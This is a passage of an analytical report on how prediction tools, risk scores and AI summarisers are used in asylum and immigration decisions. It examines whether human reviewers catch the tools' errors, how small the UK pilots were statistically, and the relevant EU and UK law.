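A model trained to predict officials' decisions can show how much those decisions depend on which official makes them. Take two judges who each receive 100 similar cases at random. Judge A grants 80 and Judge B grants 20. A model given only the facts of the cases can't predict more than 50% of the outcomes correctly, because half of these similar applicants win and half lose. If it is also given the judge in each case, it can predict "grant" for A and "refuse" for B and be right 80% of the time. The 30-point difference measures the judge's effect.

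Decisions in real courts vary widely too. Mao and colleagues put the average US denial rate at 70%, but it exceeds 95% in parts of Texas, Georgia, Tennessee and Kentucky, and some judges refuse everyone. They cite a data study that found outcomes depended mainly on the judge and the political climate, and less on the merits of the case. Nielsen and colleagues note that it emerged in 2020 that one member of Denmark's appeals board had recognised refugees at a very different rate from other members between 2012 and 2019. Some of these gaps reflect different caseloads, and a model can adjust only for recorded differences. The evidence is strongest where a court assigns cases at random.

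An authority could use this kind of model to choose which refusals to review, without using it to decide cases. Where the model had predicted a grant, a second official would reread the file without knowing why it was chosen, and the refusal would stand if that official agreed with it. The authority could review unexpected grants in the same way, but with limited staff it makes sense to begin with refusals, where a mistake can be fatal. One drawback is that caseworkers might start making the decisions they think the model will predict, to avoid a second review. A government could also misuse the findings by sending more cases to the judges who refuse most.

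#### Using prediction to decide

The best argument for going further is that a model could average out the quirks of individual judges. If 11 judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 92% of the time. A model trained on thousands of decisions works a little like such a vote, and it costs almost nothing to run. It might be a great improvement for an applicant who would otherwise face a judge who refuses everyone.

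The calculation only works if the mistakes are independent, and many mistakes in asylum cases are shared. If most officials think that a frightened man would never go to a cousin's wedding, or rely on the same outdated country report, a vote among them will repeat the error and make it look more certain. The model also uses much less information than the judges had. Its data include the applicant's nationality and religion, but not an interview answer that explained a contradiction.

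Prediction would make the decisions in the two judges' cases consistent, but the model can't distinguish between the 200 applicants, so it has to grant all of them protection or refuse them all. If 100 are really in danger, granting everyone protection covers 100 people who don't need it, and refusing everyone sends 100 people back to persecution. The authority can't tell from the data which 100 are in danger, because neither judge ever learned whose decisions had been right.

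Officials have tried prediction on less dangerous questions. Mao and colleagues report that USCIS worked on a program to predict whether it should approve applications to extend a visa, and had another to predict who was eligible for citizenship. Eligibility for citizenship depends partly on facts such as years of residence, which an officer can look up to check the prediction. Shah writes that DHS had shut down the visa program by the end of 2024.

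## Whether human review catches a tool's errors

Most outputs of asylum tools are harder to check than a prediction about citizenship, but authorities defend both by pointing out that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This defence works only if reviewers notice and correct mistakes.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch a tool's errors, a reviewer needs access to the material the tool worked from, enough time and skill to compare it with the output, and the freedom to disagree. A tool can meet one of these conditions well and another poorly.

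Suppose ACS, the British summarising tool, leaves out the Iraqi man's explanation for having mentioned only one visit by the militia. The caseworker still has the transcript. Say there is an 80% chance that they reread the relevant page before writing the decision, a 50% chance that they then see why the explanation matters, and a 90% chance that they then rewrite a draft refusal late in the day. The chance that review corrects the error is 36% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). Removing all the pressure to leave the draft alone would raise it only to 40%, while training that gave caseworkers a 75% chance of seeing why the explanation matters would raise it to 54%.

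Caseworkers using the German dialect test lack information rather than time. They have a whole interview to test the applicant's story, but the software's report contains only percentages, so they couldn't tell from it where the software went wrong, however long they had.

Staff can also notice an error and be unable to fix it. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced a border database with a system called Helios, in which officers couldn't amend records themselves. They had no dedicated way to report mistakes, according to the data protection regulator's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (ICO, 2026). They were also told not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to say whose record was wrong. In the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. The Home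 Office introduced a temporary reporting system more than a year later. In the meantime, border staff wrongly held people for extra checks because of inaccurate records, some of which colleagues may already have spotted.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what the reviewer already believes. A caseworker with automation bias would accept a false dialect flag against any applicant. One who adheres selectively would accept it against an applicant they already doubted but dismiss it for one they believed.

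Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. If people trusted machines too readily, the algorithm group would have followed the prediction more often, but it did not in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

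The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the advice, an algorithm or an expert, made no significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last, and it may not apply in countries without such a scandal.

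These experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a person. Someone who accepts bad advice from both without checking would show no automation bias in this design, so the results don't show that civil servants are good at catching errors.

Police officers have shown a pattern closer to selective adherence. In the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An experienced officer may therefore reject a recommendation that makes no sense, but an officer with a mistaken hunch will follow the recommendations that support it.

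In asylum cases, selective adherence would affect which applicants' errors go uncorrected. Suppose a dialect program wrongly flags ten truthful applicants, and the caseworker already doubts five of them because they seemed oddly calm about what had happened to them. The caseworker questions and discards the flags against the other five. Review has halved the errors, but all the remaining ones fall on the people who were already most likely to be disbelieved. The caseworker R wanted a woman's phone report because he doubted her story, and the report supported his doubts. A report full of contacts in Turkmenistan, which would have contradicted them, would have been a better test of his judgement.

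Those experiments used scores and recommendations, whereas British caseworkers read text from a language model. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues is closer to the caseworkers' situation. It gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a short course on AI, six written cases along with ChatGPT's advice on each. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. Access to the case descriptions and training in AI were not enough to cancel out the bad advice.

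Even this trial's findings apply only partly to asylum decisions. A written medical case is far shorter than a 50-page transcript, which should make errors easier to catch. It also has a correct diagnosis, and the advice proposes a diagnosis that the doctor can accept or reject. An ACS summary proposes no decision, so a caseworker may feel there is nothing to disagree with, even though the summary has influenced which parts of the account seem important. However, caseworkers who conducted the interview themselves know far more about the applicant than a doctor learns about a patient from a page of text.

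Workplace pressure also matters, because seeing an error helps little if following the tool is safer for the reviewer's career. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) describes earlier research on American child welfare workers who used a screening tool. The workers made up for its gaps with what they knew about each family, but organisational pressure sometimes led them to follow it against their best judgement.

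Pokharel and colleagues also found some evidence that caseworkers' discretion is worth protecting. They studied homelessness services in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, before the city's caseworkers had to use a vulnerability score. Simple rules could reproduce many of the caseworkers' choices. When caseworkers departed from those rules to give households more intensive help, those households stood to gain more from it than randomly chosen ones would have. These gains are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can observe how the same household would have fared with less help.

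Staff may also be less inclined to defer to a system when they make decisions together. For *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months with staff at a large shelter in Calgary, where a committee meets weekly to review serious bans from the building. These bans can leave someone outside in a Canadian winter. Committee members used a new program to look through the shelter's records but were reluctant to let the data decide. The researchers didn't test whether the committee caught errors, but its members could question one another's reading of a record, which a caseworker deciding a claim alone can't do.

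### The US detention tool

The best field evidence on how migration officers treat a tool's advice comes from immigration detention. Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that scores a person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, and recommends whether to hold them while the government tries to deport them. It doesn't judge asylum claims, though the people it scores can include asylum applicants. The Obama administration hoped it would nudge officers towards less detention.

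Officers and supervisors could disagree with the program's recommendation, but they had to enter an explanation. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. In the year after the 2012 election, officers' rate of disagreement fell from 30% to just over 15%, although the program's version stayed the same. Before the 2016 election, it rose from about 4% to almost 14%. The rate also varied with the day of the week and the mix of cases at the local office. Officers' decisions to challenge a recommendation therefore depended partly on factors unrelated to the person being assessed.

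Officers overrode nearly 22% of the recommendations from ICE's risk assessment software in its first year and 7.6% after changes in 2014, according to Department of Homeland Security figures quoted in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. Koulish and Calvo attribute part of the fall to policymakers, who had moved the recommendations closer to what officers already wanted. The administration went through 19 versions of the software in under five years, adding, deleting and reweighting risk factors to reduce disagreement. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the software became more accurate or that officers stopped checking it.

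Officers mostly wanted more detention, and they disagreed with the program more often when it rated someone a low risk than a high risk. *Punishing with Impunity* finds that the program recommended release or bond for fewer categories of people over time. The Intercept (2020) reports that data obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union show ICE removed the bond option in 2015. But an ICE spokesperson said in 2018 that the program could still make recommendations about bond.

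#### What happened when ICE removed "release"

On 5 June 2017 ICE changed its risk assessment program so that it could no longer recommend release and referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. The program then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change, and found that the share of people officers released, including on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The people arrested before and after the change were presumably much alike, so the share should have stayed about the same if officers had been deciding independently of the program.

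Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the program's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

The pattern before the change looks partly like selective adherence, since officers followed strict advice and rejected lenient advice. Selective adherence alone would not explain why deleting the lenient advice had more than a small effect. Some officers evidently released people only when the program recommended it, perhaps because the recommendation protected them if something went wrong. Automation bias or obedience could also explain why they then accepted so many recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that one reason may be ICE officers' lack of independence from their supervisors.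 By contrast, in one study Hausman cites, judges setting bail in American criminal cases overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

The choice of remedy depends on the explanation. Training in how algorithms fail might help officers who trust the program too much, but it would do little for an officer who knows that a supervisor will reverse the decision. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, ICE told reporters that its officers always make the final custody decisions. Officers also made the final decisions before June 2017, and that didn't prevent a software change from halving the release rate.

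Policy has since greatly reduced the program's role. A July 2025 memo, described in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*, made detention mandatory for everyone the government classes as an applicant for admission, with release only through a narrow power called parole. For those people, an officer's view of the risk no longer mattered, and the program's recommendation would not matter either. Montoya-Galvez (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*, reported that a federal appeals court in New York rejected the policy in April 2026, calling it the "broadest mass-detention-without-bond mandate in our Nation's history". It is unclear whether officers still use the program for people whose detention remains discretionary.

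### The UK enforcement tool

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool searches immigration records and recommends what officials should do next, such as whether to pursue someone's removal. It uses rules to include or exclude records, and it ranks the results. In a statement quoted in an ICO decision, the department said that staff accept or reject each recommendation, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool".

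Rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. In October 2024, after a year of freedom of information requests, Privacy International reported that internal Home Office documents showed officials have to explain why when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The documents also showed that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office has said there are no targets, which doesn't contradict either point.

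The extra effort of rejecting a recommendation could add up. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, and a rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance. Rejecting three adds a quarter of an hour to the day, while rejecting 15 adds an hour and a quarter. This gives an official who is unsure about a case a reason to accept the recommendation, especially late in the day.

The Home Office could reasonably want explanations for rejected recommendations, because they show where its rules go wrong, and explaining every acceptance would take far longer. But without explanations for acceptances, the department has no record of why officials agreed. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say officials sometimes accept recommendations in their clients' cases without giving any reasons. If such a decision turns out to be wrong, the file won't show whether the official considered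 the case or accepted the recommendation automatically. The department could require a sentence of explanation for a random sample of acceptances, which would take little time and leave officials unsure which ones they would have to justify.

ICE officers in the United States had to justify their disagreements with the tool in writing and still overrode more than half of its recommendations to release. This suggests that requiring an explanation doesn't stop officials who disagree strongly. The requirement probably has more effect on officials with mild doubts, and an official may have only mild doubts when a plausible recommendation is wrong.

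Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* went to the Information Commissioner on 18 August 2025. It covers IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses when reviewing electronic monitoring. According to Computer Weekly, the 94-page submission argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The documents support the claim about design, but showing that officials scrutinise too little would require data on how often they reject recommendations and how often they should. Chiusi (2026), in the October report *Automated Discrimination*, lists IPIC among the AI tools the government is testing or using. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* mentions that the uses Chiusi describes include prioritising asylum claims. The Home Office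 describes IPIC as a set of rules, which suggests that it is much simpler than the language models behind ACS and APS.

### Why the British pilot can't settle the matter

The Home Office looked into over-reliance on ACS by interviewing 11 of its users after the second phase of the 2024 pilot. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, and none thought it could, because it didn't replace any stage of the process.

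Caseworkers can't report an influence they didn't notice. A caseworker who read the summary of the Iraqi man's interview and never grasped the importance of the missing answer would sincerely say that the summary had made no difference. The interviewees' reasoning is also weak, because a summary can affect what caseworkers take from an interview without replacing it, just as a headline affects what readers take from a newspaper article.

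The Home Office also compared the two groups' outcomes and found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but conceded that the pilot was too small to test every characteristic. "No significant difference" means only that any gap could have arisen by chance, and in a small study even a large gap could.

The size of change that the pilot could have detected follows from the number of cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without. The Home Office didn't publish the share of claims that succeeded, so suppose it was about 45%. Even if the tool had no effect, the grant rates in two groups of this size would typically differ by about 5.8 percentage points, the standard error:

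√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.058

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the "power") and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the "significance level"). Meeting both standards requires a true change of about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 16 percentage points here. The pilot could therefore reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall in the grant rate from 45% to 29%. If the tool had cut the rate to 35%, so that ten more people in every hundred were refused protection, the pilot would have missed the change more often than not.

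The comparison for the most common nationality was even weaker. If a fifth of the cases in each group had that nationality, the Home Office was comparing about 67 claims with 19, and could reliably detect only a difference of about 36 percentage points or more. The APS pilot, with 270 cases in one group and 214 in the other, could detect an overall change of about 13 points or more.

The table gives the number of cases needed to detect smaller changes, assuming the same power and significance level and two groups of equal size.

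| Fall in the grant rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 45% to 35% | about 380 |
| From 45% to 40% | about 1,530 |
| From 45% to 43% | about 9,700 |

The last row may be the most realistic. Home Office specialists failed 22% of the live summaries they checked. If one in ten of the bad summaries turned a grant into a refusal, the grant rate would fall by about two percentage points, or about 20 people wrongly refused for every thousand claims. Detecting that fall would still take more than 19,000 cases in total.

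The numbers also rest on the assumption that each case is independent. But some caseworkers grant more claims than others, so 20 decisions by one person provide less information than 20 decisions by 20 people. The pilot gave the tool to some caseworkers and not to others, so a few unusually strict people in the small comparison group could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one.

A larger pilot of the same kind could still miss the problem. If bad summaries caused 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong grants, the grant rate wouldn't change, even though 100 people would have received the wrong decision. Researchers have to look at individual cases to find such errors.

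### A better test

The Home Office could test whether caseworkers notice what a summary leaves out. It would take closed files, remove identifying details about the applicant, and have ACS summarise the transcripts. Specialists would pick one answer in each transcript that clearly bears on the claim, then prepare one summary that includes it and one that omits it. For each file, a computer would randomly give a caseworker the complete summary, the incomplete one or none. Every caseworker would also get the full transcript and the usual time, and would write a decision with reasons.

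The researchers would count how often caseworkers took account of the chosen answer in their reasons. The group without summaries would show how often caseworkers overlook such an answer anyway. If caseworkers used the answer 60% of the time with only the transcript and 45% of the time with the incomplete summary, about 175 decisions per group would be enough to detect the difference. Sixty caseworkers, as many as used ACS in the first phase of the pilot, could make the 525 decisions needed for the three groups by handling about nine files each. At the pilot's average of 72 minutes per transcript, each would spend about a day and a half reading, plus time for writing. Every caseworker would have files of all three kinds, so a few strict ones couldn't distort the comparison.

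The same design could test two remedies. Some summaries could include the question number for each statement, and some caseworkers could write down their view of the claim before they open the summary. If either change closed the gap, the Home Office would have a reason to adopt it.

To test whether omissions affect outcomes, experienced assessors would read each transcript without a summary, and without knowing what the caseworker had decided or which version of the summary the caseworker had received. If they disagreed more often with caseworkers who had incomplete summaries than with those who had complete ones, that would suggest the omissions had changed decisions. Assessors disagree with one another too, so two should read some of the files independently to show how much disagreement is normal. These readings can establish only whether the caseworker would probably have decided differently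 with the whole account in mind.

The main ethical limit is that nobody may plant an omission in a live claim, because it could lead to the refusal of someone in danger. Using closed files also raises a problem, because they contain accounts of rape and torture that people gave to get protection, and removing names may not make a distinctive story anonymous. Invented transcripts would avoid this problem but might be tidier than real ones, and so easier to check.

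The caseworkers would have to know that they were in a study, so they would probably read more carefully than usual, especially if they feared that managers would see their scores. The test would therefore tend to underestimate how much they miss at work. The Home Office could reduce this problem by keeping individual results from managers and not revealing which files had incomplete summaries.

A trial on live claims could still compare ordinary ACS summaries with none. Withholding the summary from a random half of cases would not newly disadvantage any applicant, since caseworkers decided without it until April 2026. An assessor would read each transcript blind before the decision letter went out, and a senior official would review any refused claim that the assessor would have granted. Blind readings of the 3,060 cases needed to detect a five-point change would take about 3,700 hours,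 or a little over two years of one person's work. The researchers would have to record the caseworker's original decision before anyone corrected it, so that corrected errors would still be counted.

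## What the law reserves for people and what applicants can challenge

Authorities keep caseworkers in charge partly because European data protection law makes it hard to replace them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A country can pass a law allowing such decisions if the law includes safeguards. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions or sexuality, which many asylum files contain.

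A refusal of asylum clearly has legal effects, so a dispute would probably be about the meaning of "solely". If the article were read literally, an authority could easily avoid it by having someone sign whatever the software produced.

### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but wouldn't disclose the weight of each factor, arguing that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated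 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to turn to, since the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain the score.

BAMF's dialect report resembles a credit score, because both give a probability about a person. It is unclear whether caseworkers draw strongly on the report. BAMF's instructions require them to let the applicant explain a mismatch, and some caseworkers consider the report a rough guide at best. A court would want to know how often applicants succeed despite a mismatch, compared with similar applicants whose report fits, but BAMF doesn't publish these figures.

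Even that comparison might not settle the matter. If a mistaken flag led to extra questions and the refusal letter cited only the applicant's wrong answers, BAMF could argue that the caseworker relied on the answers and used the score only to plan the interview, even though the applicant might have won without the flag.

The SCHUFA case also involved two companies, whereas BAMF both runs the dialect test and decides the claim. The court's worry about a gap in protection is therefore weaker here, because applicants know whom to ask for an explanation. But BAMF can hardly explain a score if its own report contains only percentages. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims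 a trade secret must disclose the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. This right depends on Article 22, so an applicant who could bring the dialect score under that article would gain a right to an explanation as well as to human involvement.

The ruling applies less clearly to a phone report, because the caseworker has to work out what the data imply about nationality. R, the Berlin caseworker, needed an interview to build an argument from a list of Armenian contacts. If the software named a likely country of origin, the report would look much more like a credit score.

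An interview summary is even less like a score, because it gives no probability or recommendation. But a hurried caseworker may rely on it more than on a dialect report, which they know is rough. The SCHUFA test suits tools that produce a judgement about someone, so it is a poor fit for a summary tool, which can change a decision by leaving out one answer.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates tools by their intended purpose, so an applicant doesn't have to show that a tool decided the outcome. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". In migration, these are lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a person poses, tools that help examine asylum or visa applications, and tools that detect or identify people. Verfassungsblog points out that the Act doesn't ban any of them, even the lie detectors.

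The European Commission sorts examples of such software in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*. The examples below are the closest to the tools that asylum caseworkers use.

| What the software does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Infers a likely country or region of origin from speech, for use in judging a claim | High-risk |
| Checks phone data for routes, timelines or contacts and produces signals for judging a claim | High-risk |
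| Extracts all the location metadata on a device without favouring any of it | Exempt |
| Writes a neutral summary of an interview, without advice | Exempt |
| Marks differences in wording between two statements | Exempt |
| Judges whether those differences matter for credibility | High-risk |
| Files documents under fixed labels, without ranking or omitting any | Exempt |

The dialect software is clearly high-risk, but BAMF's phone reports are harder to classify. A map with a pin for every photograph seems only to extract data, but a chart of the five countries an applicant calls most also ranks the data, and BAMF uses it to check nationality. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates aspects of a person such as their movements or behaviour, so the phone software is probably high-risk too.

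The AI Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but an EU authority that bought a tool like ACS would need to know whether its summaries were "neutral". According to the AI Act Service Desk, a tool loses the exemption if it adds elements the applicant never mentioned, assesses credibility or links the account to the law. The list doesn't include omissions, although a program that only files documents may not leave any documents out. In the invented summary of the Iraqi man's interview, the model kept his admission that he had mentioned only one visit and dropped his explanation. The summary contained no additions or assessments, so the exemption might survive, even though it pointed the caseworker to an apparent contradiction. Every summary omits something, and the Commission's examples do little to clarify when an omission stops being neutral.

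The company or authority that develops a system makes the initial assessment of whether it is exempt. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has sections on this self-assessment and on preventing circumvention. An authority may use an exempt system to analyse closed files for unusual patterns in its decisions, as long as the system doesn't propose outcomes in live cases. This could benefit applicants, because the authority could find caseworkers who refuse far more often than their colleagues. Using the system to pick out individual refusals for a second look would be less clearly exempt.

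#### Oversight, and the exceptions for migration authorities

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. The agency using the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. BAMF might therefore have to add reasons to its dialect reports as well as train its staff. The experiments on human review give little reason to assume that such oversight catches errors in practice.

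Authorities will also have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide their claims. An applicant harmed by the decision can ask what role the system played.

Migration authorities get several concessions. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, so an applicant's lawyer may learn that BAMF used a tool in one case but be unable to look up what else it uses. If the authorities develop a system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises. Normally two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for migration, border control and asylum. The EU's large migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

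None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the date for tools of this kind to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. The right to ask about a system's role depends on the same classification, so applicants probably can't use it before then. The Act's 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. DIAS has been in use since 2017, so it may not have to comply until 2030 unless BAMF substantially redesigns it.

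### Interviews and officials under the new EU procedure

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), which sets a common asylum procedure for European Union member states and took effect in June 2026, already gives applicants more ordinary protections. With few exceptions, an authority must interview applicants about the substance of their claims before refusing them. The interviewer must be competent to take account of circumstances such as age, gender and trauma. Officials must know the relevant law and assess each claim individually, objectively and impartially, using up-to-date country information. They can ask experts for advice. The authority must give its reasons for any refusal in writing.

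These requirements do not stop an official from using software. But they would make a refusal based only on a dialect score very hard to defend, because the official has to consider the applicant's own statements and explain the result.

The regulation is more specific about the interview record. The authority must make an audio recording and put a transcript, or a thorough report of the main points, in the file. The applicant can point out translation errors and other mistakes before the authority decides. An authority that used a language model to write the official report would have to let the applicant correct it. If the authority kept a full transcript and gave the caseworker a separate AI summary, as the Home Office does, the applicant could correct the transcript but might never see the summary.

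### Automated decisions in British law

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British Article 22 with looser rules, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

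The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, including data about politics, religion and sexuality. These decisions can be fully automated only with explicit consent, or if they meet legal conditions that include a substantial public interest. Most asylum claims involve such data, so the relaxed rules don't allow the Home Office to automate them freely.

However, these rules cover only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". A caseworker who interviews an applicant, reads the transcript and writes the reasons is clearly involved. One who writes the letter from an AI summary does a worse job but still weighs the evidence and chooses the outcome. It is less clear whether a caseworker is meaningfully involved when they sign a letter whose key finding came from a chatbot, as may have happened to the Moroccan woman. Ministers can specify what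 counts as meaningful involvement. The rules on automated decisions offer little help to most applicants with a faulty summary, who would have to rely on the older law on how officials must treat people and evidence.

### The 2026 legal opinion

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, develops those arguments. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned the opinion and published it in March, and no court has to follow it. Based on public information, the barristers thought caseworkers were not delegating their decisions or giving up their independent judgement. They found no breach if a caseworker uses the summaries as an aid but properly considers all the original material.

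#### Fairness

Their boldest claim is that applicants have a common law right to know that officials are using AI in their case and how, and to see what it produced. They think the Home Office's silence is "likely to be unlawful". The argument is strongest for ACS, because applicants know best what they said in the interview.

The Home Office could reply that it doesn't send applicants a caseworker's private notes either, and that the transcript is the real evidence. This is a serious objection, since fairness doesn't normally require officials to share every working document. But caseworkers have to read or hear the answers before they can take even poor notes on them, whereas a summary they read first may leave some answers out. The objection is therefore stronger the more closely caseworkers read the transcript.

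#### Missing evidence and errors of fact

A caseworker must take every material fact into account. According to the Open Rights Group opinion, it isn't enough for software to process a fact if the caseworker never considers it. If the Iraqi man's caseworker relied on the summary and missed answer 47, the man could challenge the refusal for ignoring relevant evidence. If the caseworker relied on a wrong date in the summary, the ground would be a material error of fact.

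The barristers also argue that a department has to find out whether a tool works before adopting it. They say the Home Office should have measured how often both tools make mistakes and checked whether they worsen decisions or disadvantage some groups, and whether something simpler would do. They suggest an index of the paragraphs in a transcript that mention torture, which would save much of the searching and leave the applicant's words intact. For country information, they say the department could add subheadings to its notes. They also expect monitoring to continue after launch, but according to the Electronic Immigration Network, the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August that testing of APS had stopped.

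Some of their evidence was weak. They relied on the pilot's rejected ACS summaries, which never reached caseworkers, and on some users' lack of confidence in APS, which isn't an error rate. They also wrongly assumed that APS answers contain no references. The failure rate in live ACS summaries, which came out months later, supports their argument much better.

Because of the same risks, they think that letting AI decide a claim would breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids sending people to face torture or inhuman treatment and requires a rigorous assessment of the danger. In their view, using AI as an aid need not breach it, provided that safeguards, including a robust appeals process, stop its errors from affecting the result.

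#### Data protection and equality

An interview summary is personal data, so the Home Office must keep it accurate and be open about how it uses it. People can normally ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. The barristers conclude that the Home Office breaches these duties if it produces an inaccurate summary, fails to tell applicants about the tool, or refuses to show them the text. An omission may also make a summary inaccurate, because British law treats data as inaccurate if they are misleading about a fact. A summary that implied the Iraqi man was at home for both visits would probably be inaccurate in this sense.

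The Home Office can withhold data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The barristers couldn't foresee how this exemption would apply. Using it to withhold the summary seems hard to justify, because an applicant who can already check the transcript would learn very little from the summary that would help him deceive anyone.

Public bodies must consider how a policy affects groups such as women or religious minorities. Because the Home Office hadn't published its equality assessments, the barristers couldn't be satisfied that it had met this duty, though this doesn't show that it breached the duty. Ministers told Parliament that the department had completed equality and data protection assessments for both tools before the pilots, according to Parallel Parliament. In April they intended to publish updated equality assessments once ACS was in use, but hadn't decided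 whether to publish the data protection assessments. By October the department had released the data protection assessments only in redacted form, as the Open Rights Group found, and Illingworth reported that the equality assessments were still unpublished.

#### The government's answer

Ministers have mostly repeated that AI makes no decisions and caseworkers must read all the evidence. This addresses the barristers' complaint that they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, but not their request for technical checks and an audit trail to confirm that caseworkers do so.

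In June, Alsherif and Deen reported that the Home Office had confirmed it did not follow the government's own AI Playbook, and had cited the pilots when explaining why. Under the Playbook, first published in February 2025, departments are meant to understand a tool's limits, keep meaningful human control and be open with the public. The barristers thought it unlikely that the Home Office has a direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, but they expect courts to consider it when judging what is fair and reasonable.

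### An applicant who suspects a faulty summary

Suppose the Home Office refuses the Iraqi man's claim. The refusal letter says he gave no reason for mentioning only one of the militia's visits at screening, but he remembers giving a reason.

The applicant can check his interview record, which Illingworth notes applicants are allowed to correct. But the record is accurate and includes answer 47. The mistake arose later, and he cannot find out how. When asked in April how applicants learn about the use of AI, Norris replied that the Home Office does not give them "process and/or tooling details" and that AI had not changed this, according to Parallel Parliament. In reply to an earlier information request, the department had justified not telling applicants by saying that ACS was only an additional aid.

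An applicant who has heard about ACS from a lawyer or a newspaper can request his personal data and specify that he wants the summary. The Home Office could send it, withhold it under the immigration exemption or say that it no longer has it. If it refuses, he can complain to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, but he may have to lodge his appeal before he gets an answer. Few lawyers would think to ask for the summary. According to Bot Mutiny, Sara Alsherif of the Open Rights Group told Wired that few migrant organisations or legal practitioners know the tools are in use.

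He doesn't need the summary to win his appeal, because a tribunal judge looks at the claim afresh and his lawyer can point to answer 47. Judges allowed 39.5% of the 14,117 asylum appeals they decided in 2025, but most appellants could not find a legal aid lawyer, according to ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom update on 2025*. Without a lawyer, he would have to notice for himself that a single answer in a 50-page transcript contradicts the letter. Amnesty UK has warned that the government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions, the Electronic Immigration Network reports.

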